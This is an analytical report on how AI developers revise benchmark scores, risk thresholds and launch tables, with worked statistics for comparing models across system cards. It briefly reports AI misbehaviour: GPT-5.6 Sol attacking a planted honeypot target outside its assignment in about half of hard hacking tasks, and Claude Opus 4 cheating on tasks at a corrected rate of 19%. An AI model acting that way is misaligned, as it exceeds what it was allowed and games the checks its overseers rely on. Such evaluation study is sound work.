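SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models for biological risk, has also focused on experts. It concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". In July, OpenAI reported SecureBio's view that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A trial with novices can't measure how much a model helps such experts.

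OpenAI published two accounts of one of SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.5. In the PDF version of the card, OpenAI wrote that the model had "stronger guardrails" than its leading predecessor. In the web version, it wrote that the model regularly steered risky questions towards safer answers, consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. The web version matches SecureBio's own report. Its update note mentions only added information about safeguards for developers' access, so readers can't tell from the note that the two versions differ on whether GPT-5.5 was an improvement.

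None of the Anthropic corrections described earlier reversed a risk rating. The closest case is the redrawn chart on evading DNA order screening, which showed part of the evidence on biological risk.

### Changed thresholds

A risk judgement can also change because the developer moves the threshold. OpenAI raised one of its biology thresholds and lowered another between the GPT-5.5 card in April and the GPT-5.6 card in July.

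| Test | Threshold, April | Threshold, July | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binding (pass@4) | 50% | 30% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| DNA design (win rate) | 80% | 90% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.7% |

In the protein-binding test, the model sees five similar candidate proteins and must identify the one that binds to a target. In the DNA test, it designs sequences meant to attach strongly to certain proteins that control genes, and OpenAI compares them with designs from Ledidi, a free program.

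In April, OpenAI justified the 50% threshold by arguing that errors compound in biological projects, so a model becomes a concern only when it succeeds at each step fairly often. In July, OpenAI repeated this argument for the 30% threshold and added that it had surveyed 20 independent experts and consulted its own. Compounding errors are a reason for a higher threshold, so they can't explain the reduction. Over three steps, a 50% success rate at each step gives a 12.5% chance of overall success, and a 30% rate gives 2.7%. The lower threshold must come from the experts' judgement, but OpenAI did not publish their answers.

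For DNA design, OpenAI cited the same survey and argued that a model would have to beat Ledidi very often to matter, because Ledidi is simple and anyone can use it. OpenAI did not mention the April thresholds when it explained the July ones.

All four models are far below both the old and new thresholds, so no verdict would differ under the old ones, but the changes affect how close the models seem to danger. On protein binding, GPT-5.5 was 49.6 points below the threshold in April, and Sol was 22.4 points below it in July. The gap shrank by 27.2 points, of which 7.2 came from the better score and 20 from the lower threshold. On DNA design, the gap grew by about ten points although the scores were almost equal.

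The revision could change the verdict on a future model. A model that scored 40% on protein binding would have passed as safe in April but would cross the threshold in July. An 85% win rate on DNA design would have crossed the threshold in April but would not in July. So if you record only that a model was "below the threshold", you can't tell whether a later model that is above it has improved.

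Scores on the protein-binding test also depend on its instructions. OpenAI doesn't tell the model that exactly one candidate binds. If it did, and if naming that candidate is enough for success, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, which is above both thresholds.

The meaning of crossing a threshold also changed. In April, OpenAI called 50% on protein binding its threshold "for biorisk concern". In July, it used both tests to decide whether a model was Critical, the level above High. A Critical model could help experts create new threats. OpenAI also added a third test, on predicting which variants of a harmless virus shell will assemble properly. Sol scored 0.529 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.528 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, against a provisional threshold of 0.600. Of the three tests, this one had the scores closest to the threshold,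 and both models would have crossed a threshold of 0.5.

Two of the expert benchmarks for the High level also have new descriptions. For virology, OpenAI used 22.1% in the spring and called it the median expert score. In July it called the same number the mean and set a threshold of 31%, its estimate of the score that one expert in five would beat. Every model it tested exceeds both figures. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI kept the figure of 54% but called it the experts' "consensus" score in April and their "80th-percentile" score in July. These are different measures, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Sol scored 43.5%, which is below the threshold under either description.

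How close a result is to a threshold can depend on the threshold's unit. In April, OpenAI said that a 30% jump over GPT-5.4 on a set of biochemistry tests would call for further investigation. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26% and GPT-5.4 scored 30.97%, a gain of 8.29 percentage points. OpenAI measured such gains in points, so GPT-5.5 Pro was far below the threshold. Relative to GPT-5.4's score, the gain is 27%, just below the threshold.

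## September 2026: the changing launch figures for GPT-6 Astra

Most of the revisions described so far appeared weeks or months after the original scores. But on 3 September 2026, OpenAI revised scores in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra within about three hours of publishing it. The revised scores included some of Astra's and some for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's models. OpenAI reversed several of the changes over the next two days.

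### Five measures in three hours

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reconstructs the edits from Internet Archive copies of the post. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. The company first blamed the withdrawal on a bug in its publishing software, then on an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

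The first archived copy of OpenAI's post dates from 2:23 p.m. The scores on five measures had changed in the copy from 5:20 p.m. Many people still couldn't open the post at 3:50 p.m., so most early readers probably saw the second set of scores. The last column of the table comes from a copy of the post stored on 5 September, and the other columns come from Forlini.

| Measure and model | 3 Sept., 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept., 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept., evening | 5 Sept. |
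|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
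| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Forlini gives no time for the coding and health changes. They are in the 5:20 column because they bring the total to five, the number of measures she counted there. The coding test is probably Terminal-Bench 4.0, the only one on which OpenAI lists 57.9% for Astra.

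Of the eight changed scores, four made Astra look better against the other models and four made it look worse, so the count doesn't support TNW's claim that the pattern "runs mostly one way", in Astra's favour. But the two most striking changes, the halved hallucination rate and Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points in mathematics, both helped Astra.

By 5 September, OpenAI had restored the first published values in all five rows for hallucination, ExploitBench and FrontierMath. The lasting changes were 0.2 points for Astra in coding and 1.5 and 1.9 points for the two Claude models in health. The older Claude Fable 5 has a FrontierMath score of 90.2% in a 10 September copy of the post's Filipino version, but 87.8% in the 5 September English copy. OpenAI may have edited the post again, or the two language versions may already have differed.

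### The launch post and the system card

All of these edits are in the launch post, a marketing document that, unlike Astra's system card, has no changelog. On 5 September, the post's only sign that any number in the table had changed was a footnote about Sol's ExploitBench score.

Other people's articles can still show old values after a lab revises them. Vellum, a software company, cites OpenAI's table as showing that Fable 5.1 scored 70% on the public version of ExploitBench, but the 5 September copy of the table lists that 70% under Opus 5. Either Vellum misread the table or OpenAI moved the number.

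The two documents also use similar names for different tests. The "internal hallucination benchmark" in the launch post seems to count false claims a model makes about its own abilities and tools. OpenAI lists it under alignment and writes that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities. That claim fits 12.2% and 4.2%, a ratio of 2.9, but not the temporary 9.4% and 2%, a ratio of 4.7. In the card's hallucination section, OpenAI instead reports factual errors in conversations that users had flagged.

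OpenAI has published three scores for Sol on a honeypot test, which sets very hard hacking tasks and measures how often the model attacks a planted target outside the assignment. Sol's rate is 48.2% in the launch post, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort in the system card, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test in an appendix of 22 September. Astra's rate is zero in all three places, so it did better than Sol whichever figure is used. OpenAI explains the third figure but not the gap between the first two, which could be due to a different effort level.

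Astra's score on HealthBench Professional also differs, from 63.4 in the launch post to 64.7 in the card, which OpenAI corrected on 22 September for a "misconfiguration". The card may originally have shown 63.4 too. The correction increases Astra's lead over Sol from 2.9 to 4.2 points. OpenAI doesn't say what the misconfiguration was or whether it also affected the Claude models, which OpenAI tested itself for the launch post. Until that is clear, comparing Astra's 64.7 with the Claude scores in the post is risky.

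### One FrontierMath problem is worth 2.4 points

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. OpenAI doesn't say how many problems the test has, but the scores suggest 41. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, Sol's 80.5% matches 33, and the 90.2% later listed for Fable 5 matches 37. Fable 5.1's three scores match 36 (87.8%), 32 (78%) and 34 (83%). OpenAI prints the last as 83.0%, although 34 out of 41 is 82.9%, perhaps because someone rounded it to a whole number first. Epoch AI's own count would confirm or correct the inferred total.

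If it is right, each problem is worth 2.4 points, and Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points came from four problems. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 went from four problems to eight, then to six and back to four.

These few problems change whether Astra's lead is statistically significant. If the two models had equal ability and their results were independent, Fisher's exact test gives about a 1.4% chance of a gap at least as extreme as 40 against 32. The chance is 5.7% for 40 against 34 and 20% for 40 against 36. So the lead was significant at the usual 5% level on the afternoon of the launch, narrowly missed that level the next evening, and was well short of it the day after. A problem-by-problem comparison would be better, since both models presumably faced the same 41 problems, but OpenAI published only the totals.

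### Two explanations for Sol's ExploitBench score

The changed ExploitBench score comes from OpenAI's own set of 20 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The public version has 41 older flaws, and Sol scored 78.5% on it. OpenAI built the newer set because the older flaws might have been in Astra's training data.

With one attempt at each of the 20 flaws, Sol could score 5% or 10% but not 5.5%. If every flaw got the same number of attempts, it would take at least ten per flaw, or 200 in total, to produce all the published values. Sol's score would then represent 11 successes before the edit and 23 after it, and Astra's 39% would represent 78.

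OpenAI told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy for Sol. It did restore the 5.5%, but it added a footnote that supports the higher number. OpenAI calls the 5.5% an "artifact" of the benchmark's 300-turn limit in that footnote, and customers who run Sol at maximum effort would not face this limit. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings while hitting fewer limits.

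The higher score is therefore unrealistic under one explanation and the lower score under the other. Both explanations may be partly true, since the higher score could come from an unavailable setting that also used fewer turns. Astra succeeded about seven times as often as Sol by the lower figure and 3.4 times as often by the higher. The table shows the larger lead, but readers can calculate both from the footnote.

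### ARC-AGI-3: which scores belong together

The gap between 99.9% and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was misleading even without any edits, because only Astra's score comes from the harness that keeps the model's reasoning.

OpenAI explained in July how the Standard harness had lowered Sol's score. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's two settings, retained reasoning and compression, raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

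Other companies' models also score higher with a different harness. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%.

| Model | Standard harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (keeps reasoning) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no score on the same games |
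| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (Strands Agents) |

As TNW concluded, the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Comparing both models in the harness that keeps reasoning would also be fair, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. If that harness raised Sol's score by the same factor as it did on the public games, Sol would score about 22%, but that is only a rough guess.

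The last column shows that a score near 100% can depend heavily on the software around the model. It doesn't show that Opus 5 is as good as Astra, because Strands Agents doesn't name the games it used in its summary, and its harness may give a model tools that Astra didn't have. OpenAI's launch table lists Opus 5 at 30.2% beside Astra's 99.9%, so Anthropic's model is at the same disadvantage there as Sol.

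There are good arguments for both harnesses. ARC Prize wants to know how models compare when every developer's model gets the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with that. OpenAI wants to measure what its customers get, and customers can use both settings. OpenAI's harness was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for Astra's best run, compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness.

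Astra's own score had changed before the launch. In a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists under embargo, it was 98.6%, according to Forlini. ARC Prize's results offer a likely reason, because Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% one setting below "xhigh", at high effort. OpenAI may simply have replaced the result at the top setting with the best result at any setting. (Forlini gives the live figure as 99.99%, but the copy of 5 September has 99.9%, as ARC Prize does.)

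### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. It said it had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

Later changes to the post support this. The company doubled Sol's ExploitBench score, raised two of Anthropic's health scores and put Astra's hallucination rate back up to 4.2%, which it would probably not have done if it only wanted flattering numbers. The 5 September version is, if anything, slightly more favorable to Anthropic than the first copy.

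Random variation explains some of the changes better than others. Fable 5.1 could plausibly solve four fewer FrontierMath problems in a second run if it had about an even chance of solving each of ten or more of them. But OpenAI may not have run the model itself, since Forlini writes that companies' scores for rival models usually come from published leaderboards. In that case, OpenAI may have replaced one published score with another.

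The changes in the hallucination rates are harder to attribute to chance. Astra's rate fell by 2.2 points and Sol's by 2.8 at the same time, and both then returned to exactly their old values. Two new runs would be unlikely to produce that pattern. More likely, OpenAI corrected something that affected both models, such as the grader or the set of questions, then withdrew the correction and restored the old results. OpenAI has not explained either step.

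The two Claude models' health scores rose by similar amounts, which also suggests a common cause. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted for length, so a change in the grader or the adjustment could have raised both scores. OpenAI also replaced Fable 5.1's refusals with answers from Opus 5, but that can't explain why Opus 5's own score rose.

The coding change fits OpenAI's explanation least well. If scores vary by a few points from run to run, 57.9% is no better an estimate than 57.7%, so there was no reason to replace one with the other.

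### The charge of rerunning tests until scores improve

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suggested another explanation to Forlini: AI developers sometimes rerun a test under different conditions to get a higher score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Reuel and Hardy said that this takes little time and makes for better marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's system card contained "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

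A table of real scores can still mislead, as in the dispute over Llama 4. To see how much selection can add to a score, suppose a model attempts 41 problems. It always solves 30, never solves three, and has an even chance on each of the other eight, so it solves 34 on average, or 82.9%.

Let F(x) be the chance that the model solves at most x of the eight uncertain problems in one run. The best of k independent runs is at most x only if all k runs are, which has probability F(x)^k. The expected number of uncertain problems solved in the best run is therefore the sum of

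1 − F(x)^k

over x from 0 to 7. Adding the 30 certain problems gives the expected best score:

| Runs | Expected best result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0 of 41 | 82.9% |
| 2 | 34.8 | 84.8% |
| 3 | 35.2 | 85.8% |
| 6 | 35.8 | 87.2% |

Reporting the best of six runs instead of a single run raises a model's expected score by 4.3 points, even though the model hasn't changed. If a developer did this for its own model but reported a single run for an equally good rival, its model would usually appear to be ahead by about that much. If it reported the rival's worst of six runs instead, the expected gap would be 8.6 points.

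OpenAI openly makes one selection of this kind by reporting the highest score at any effort level in its launch post. This is partly legitimate because customers can also choose the effort level, but some of the difference between levels is luck, which they can't choose. In the harness that keeps reasoning, Astra's scores at six levels average 98.3%, and the best is 1.6 points higher. That top score came from high effort, although one would expect the two higher settings to do at least as well.

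If OpenAI takes the best level for every model, much of the bonus cancels out when the models are compared. OpenAI doesn't say whether it does this for scores from elsewhere. The bonus is also small near 100%, so it can't explain much of Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath, where the model had only one problem left to solve.

None of this shows that OpenAI reran its tests that afternoon to get better scores. Forlini suggests a rerun only as a possible reason for the 0.2-point rise in coding. The reversals are evidence against a general policy of keeping the better number, unless OpenAI made them because people had noticed the edits. OpenAI was still considering one of the reversals when it answered Fortune's questions.

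### Evidence that could settle it

A record of every run, including those OpenAI didn't use, would be the best evidence. It would show whether OpenAI ran Fable 5.1 a second time because the first run had a wrong setting, or ran it six times and printed the lowest score. OpenAI published no such record for any of the five measures. ARC Prize published one for ARC-AGI-3, with scores and costs at six effort levels in both harnesses, so readers can trace the 98.6% in the draft.

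A specific reason also helps, especially one that doesn't depend on whether the new score is better. The 300-turn limit is such a reason because it is a fault others could check, and OpenAI gave both scores with it. The card's "misconfiguration" is much weaker because nobody outside OpenAI can tell what went wrong. For the hallucination, FrontierMath, coding and Claude health scores, OpenAI gave only its general statement about noise and fixes.

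A real fix should also apply to every model that had the fault, whether it raises or lowers the score. The paired changes in the hallucination and health scores seem to fit this pattern. On FrontierMath, the scores for Sol and Fable 5.1 changed while Astra's stayed at 97.6%, which could mean that OpenAI reran only the other models or that Astra got the same result twice.

OpenAI published the number of items in the recent ExploitBench set but not in the hallucination test, which makes it hard to judge whether Astra's change from 4.2% to 2% was due to chance. If the test had about 500 independent items, the change would exceed two standard errors, but with 100 it could easily be chance.

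### Proposals for disclosing revisions

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, the computing budget, the harness and the grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. But he would like it to become an industry norm for companies that revise a score to report what changed about the evaluation.

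Anthropic already did this for BrowseComp, and OpenAI's footnote on ExploitBench comes close. In Astra's card, OpenAI also explains that it changed how it scores the public ExploitBench to match the official leaderboard, a change that slightly raised the scores. It doesn't print Sol's old score beside the new one, so readers have to find the July card to compare them.

ARC Prize has gone further for its own benchmark and will report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, labeling each one. This would have prevented the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. A rule about revised scores would not have applied, because neither number was a revision.

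Chen's norm has a similar gap. It applies only once a score is public, so a developer can run a test six times before launch, publish the best result, and never need to revise it. A strict rule about revisions might even encourage this, since each later correction would attract attention. To close the gap, a developer would have to fix the settings and the number of runs in advance, or publish all the runs.

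## How to compare models across cards that report different values

Until developers publish all their runs, readers comparing models have to work with the scores in the cards. The steps below start with the comparisons that need the fewest assumptions.

1. Look for one table in one card that lists both models.
2. Check that the two scores come from known snapshots and from the same tasks, harness, metric and budget.
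3. Use the launch score to find out what people knew at the time, and the restated score to compare the models now.
4. Record every value with the date of its card.
5. If no table lists both models, look for a third model that connects two tables.
6. Work out how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Checking a shared table

A developer that scores several models for one table usually gives them all the same version of the test. But it may copy some scores from an older card or count refusals differently for one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 in July. These exceptions tend to appear in the footnotes and the surrounding text.

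OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is unusually clear about which versions OpenAI tested. The new model's scores are for the version shipped on 26 February 2026, and the older models' scores are for their latest versions on that date. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says in one place that older models' values come from "recent snapshots" and in another from "the latest versions". A recent snapshot may not be the latest, so the card's date is only a rough guide to which version OpenAI tested.

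Two models in one table can also differ in how often they refuse and how much computation they get. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 given extra training to help biologists. This version scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so if GPT-5.5 refused some of the test questions, those refusals account for part of the 7.4-point gap. The card's risk tests also include GPT-5.5 Pro, which had roughly ten times the computing budget.

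Two models can sometimes be compared even if they were tested with different budgets. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had a smaller budget than GPT-5.5 Pro, so if it scores higher on a test, the budget can't be the reason.

### Launch scores and restated scores

Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4's cheating rate from 5% to 19%. Readers need the corrected rate to compare the model with Opus 4.1, but they still need the original to judge what customers could have known in June 2025.

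When a restated score comes from a newer snapshot, both values can be right, because the launch score was measured on the model people used in the first weeks and the restated score on a later version with the same name.

The date matters because a card's text can change too. The GPT-5.4 card first described OpenAI's virology test as a set of 350 questions. The web version calls the test "multi-select" and leaves out the number, so a reader could think the two descriptions refer to different tests. A good record of a score would read "GPT-5.4, HealthBench, no length adjustment, 62.6%, card of 5 March 2026", followed by the date the reader saw it.

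### Linking through a bridge model

Suppose model A has a score only on the old version of a test, and model C only on the new one. A bridge model, B, has a score on both. The estimated lead of C over A is

(B's old score − A's old score) + (C's new score − B's new score)

For example, suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 70% on the old version, while B scores 50% and model C scores 65% on the new one. B leads A by 10 points and C leads B by 15, so C's estimated lead over A is 25 points.

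The sum is correct only if the new version changes all three models' scores by the same number of points. B lost 20 points, so A would have to score 40% on the new version and C 85% on the old one. Real shifts can be uneven. For example, GPT-5.4 lost far more points than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench between March and April.

Two versions of a test can't differ by the same number of points for every model when some scores are near 100%. Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 95% on an easy old version, while B scores 60% and C scores 90% on a harder new one. Adding the differences gives C a 45-point lead over A, but implies that C would have scored 125% on the old version.

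A more realistic assumption is that the new version divides every model's odds of success by the same factor. B's odds fell from 19:1 to 1.5:1. Applying the same change to the other models, A would score about 24% on the new version, and C would have scored about 99% on the old one. C's lead over A would then be 66 points on the new version and 19 on the old, neither of which matches the 45 points from simple addition.

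The same thing happens near 0%. If B falls from 50% to 10%, subtracting the same 40 points from a model that scored 20% on the old version gives −20%. Dividing its odds by the same factor as B's gives about 3%. This still assumes that both models' odds change by the same factor, which is wrong if the new version contains a kind of task at which one of them is especially weak.

Each bridge also adds random error. If every score has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, a direct comparison has a standard error of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. A comparison through one bridge involves four scores, so its standard error is 4 × √4, or 8 points. With two bridges, it is 4 × √6, or 9.8 points. Shifts that differ between models add further error, which a longer test would not average out. When several models have scores on both versions, a reader can check whether their shifts agree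 before relying on any of them.

### METR's change of suite

METR's time horizons offer a real test of linking, because METR published old and new values for the same models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) describes enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old ones were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

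METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR's table of changes gives both the old and new values for seven models.

| Model | Old 50% time horizon (minutes) | New 50% time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
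| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The shifts differ widely between models. If METR had not retested GPT-4 (1106), a reader could still estimate the ratio of Opus 4.5's time horizon to GPT-4 (1106)'s on the new suite by using a third model tested on both suites. Because time horizons range from minutes to hours, it makes sense to multiply ratios rather than add differences. With GPT-5 as the third model, the estimate is (138 / 8.5) × (320 / 214), or about 24. The first ratio compares GPT-5 with GPT-4 (1106) on the old suite, and the second compares Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 on the new one. The estimate is 35 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 with the other GPT-4. The direct ratio on the new suite is 89.

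Links between more similar models work better. The estimated ratio from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 2.2 when linked through GPT-5 and 2.9 when linked through Opus 4, compared with a direct ratio of 2.6.

METR notes that the new values generally lie within the old confidence intervals. GPT-4 (1106) is an exception, with a new value of 3.6 minutes and an old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. For the other models, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the old and new suites share most of their tasks. METR acknowledges this limitation for the trend.

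METR ran some models in both harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the tasks. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes, but readers can't derive a fixed correction for other models from these figures.

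The restatement made recent progress look faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time of the best time horizon fell from 165 days to 131. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, but the restated trend combines old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models, and METR did not adjust the old values for the change of suite. If the three early models' time horizons would have fallen as much on the new suite as those of the GPT-4 versions did, the combined trend starts too high and growth on the new suite is faster than it shows.

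*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast posted on GreaterWrong, depends more on the choice of starting year than on the new tasks in METR's update. It treats faster progress as the main news in that update and estimates that time horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 110 days. METR's old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and the new suite gives 89.

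METR's website offers versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the results side by side and labels 1.1 as current. METR also released the data for both. This is more than OpenAI did for its restated scores, and it makes the calculations above possible.

Even so, the label "1.1" is not enough to identify a value. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that its correction of 3 March lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. The January values in the table above predate it. METR's model is

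chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The mistake was a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve takes longer to come down to 50%, so its time horizon was too long. For weak models, the error tended to go the other way.

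Time horizons are sensitive to the method and tasks used to calculate them. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, METR counted all failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer affected the shape of the curve. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Readers comparing two time horizons should therefore check that METR used the same method and tasks for both.

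### Paired comparison

METR's comparison of the two harnesses also shows that comparing results task by task can detect a difference that isn't clear from the overall confidence intervals. o3's old-task results were 94 and 78 minutes, with confidence intervals of 49 to 171 and 39 to 150, which overlap almost completely. Yet when METR compared o3's success on each task using a paired t-test, it found a statistically significant advantage for Vivaria.

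Pairing helps because some questions are hard for every model. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores, and when one subtracts the results question by question, much of that shared bad luck cancels. If r is the correlation between two models' results across the questions, then

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the separate scores. With r = 0 this is the usual formula for independent results. The more the models tend to succeed on the same questions, the smaller the error becomes.

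For questions marked right or wrong, it is enough to count those on which the models disagree. If only the first model solves b of n questions and only the second solves c, the difference in their scores is (b − c) / n, and

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference. The formula is the standard deviation of these values divided by √n.

Suppose one model solves 140 of 200 questions (70%) and another solves 130 (65%). If the two scores are treated as independent, the 5-point lead has a standard error of 4.7 points, so it could easily be chance. If the question-by-question results show that both models solved the same 125 questions, the first alone solved another 15, and the second alone solved another 5, the standard error is 2.2 points and the lead is more than two standard errors.

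System cards rarely include results for each question, so outsiders usually have to use the wider range. A developer could publish b and c without revealing any questions.

Confidence intervals also need to account for similarity between questions. METR groups its tasks into about 80 families and calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. Drawing tasks without first drawing families would treat near-copies as independent evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

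### A worked example: TroubleshootingBench

TroubleshootingBench tests whether a model can find the error in a laboratory procedure. Scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves and wrote three questions about each, 156 in total. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports scores of 32.75% for GPT-5 and 35.75% for GPT-5.4. In the July card, it reports 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The standard errors of the three scores are 3.8, 3.8 and 4.0 points. The table shows the gains between models, first assuming that the models' results are independent and then assuming an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between them.

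| Comparison | Gain (points) | Standard error, independent | 95% range, independent | Standard error if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | −7.5 to 13.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | 12.25 | 5.5 | 1.4 to 23.1 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 to Sol | 15.25 | 5.5 | 4.5 to 26.0 | 3.9 |

The data do not support a gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, even though both scores come from the same card. A paired comparison would hardly help, because the correlation between the two models' results would have to exceed about 0.9 for a 3-point gain to be significant. OpenAI's comment that GPT-5.4 scored "slightly above prior models" accurately describes the scores but is not evidence of greater skill.

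Chance would not easily produce gains as large as Sol's if the 156 questions were independent. They may not be, since three questions about one procedure are likely to be easy or hard together. If the correlation between questions on the same procedure is c, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2c. Sol's lead over GPT-5.4 is no longer significant at the 5% level once c exceeds about 0.14, while its lead over GPT-5 remains significant up to about 0.5. However, none of the three scores corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 156, so OpenAI probably averaged several attempts, which would make the true errors somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

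The comparison with Sol also uses figures from two cards, so it depends on the test having stayed the same. There is good evidence that the questions did, since OpenAI describes the same 52 procedures, 12 experts and 36.4% threshold in both cards, but it does not name the grader in either description.

A bigger worry is that OpenAI doesn't say in either description whether refusals count as successes. If Sol's 48.0% includes credit for only three refused questions and GPT-5.4's 35.75% includes none, removing that credit would leave a lead of 10.3 points, which would no longer be statistically significant if the two models' results were treated as independent. Reasoning effort could matter too, since the July card shows results at several effort levels and 48.0% is the highest score OpenAI mentions for the new models.

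GPT-5.5 could link the April and July results, because OpenAI tested it in April and compared Sol with it in July. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 scored higher than Sol and suggests noise or saturation as the reason. Saturation seems unlikely at a score of 48%, unless about half of the questions are faulty or too hard for any current model. Noise is the simpler explanation, because a ten-point lead for either model would not be statistically significant. So if there was a real gain after GPT-5.4, it probably came with GPT-5.5, and this test provides no evidence that Sol added to it.

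### Independent series

Outside testers can help settle such a case. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of its four tests of biological knowledge, Sol outperformed every model SecureBio had tested before. These tests draw on laboratory work as well as research, so the result makes a real gain since GPT-5.4 more likely. But TroubleshootingBench has different questions, so the result doesn't confirm the size of the gain on that benchmark.

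In an outside series, one organisation tests models from several developers and has no product of its own among them. It can also check for problems that a developer's card can't rule out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that Epoch held back. If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems available to OpenAI. Fisher's exact test gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this extreme between equally hard sets.

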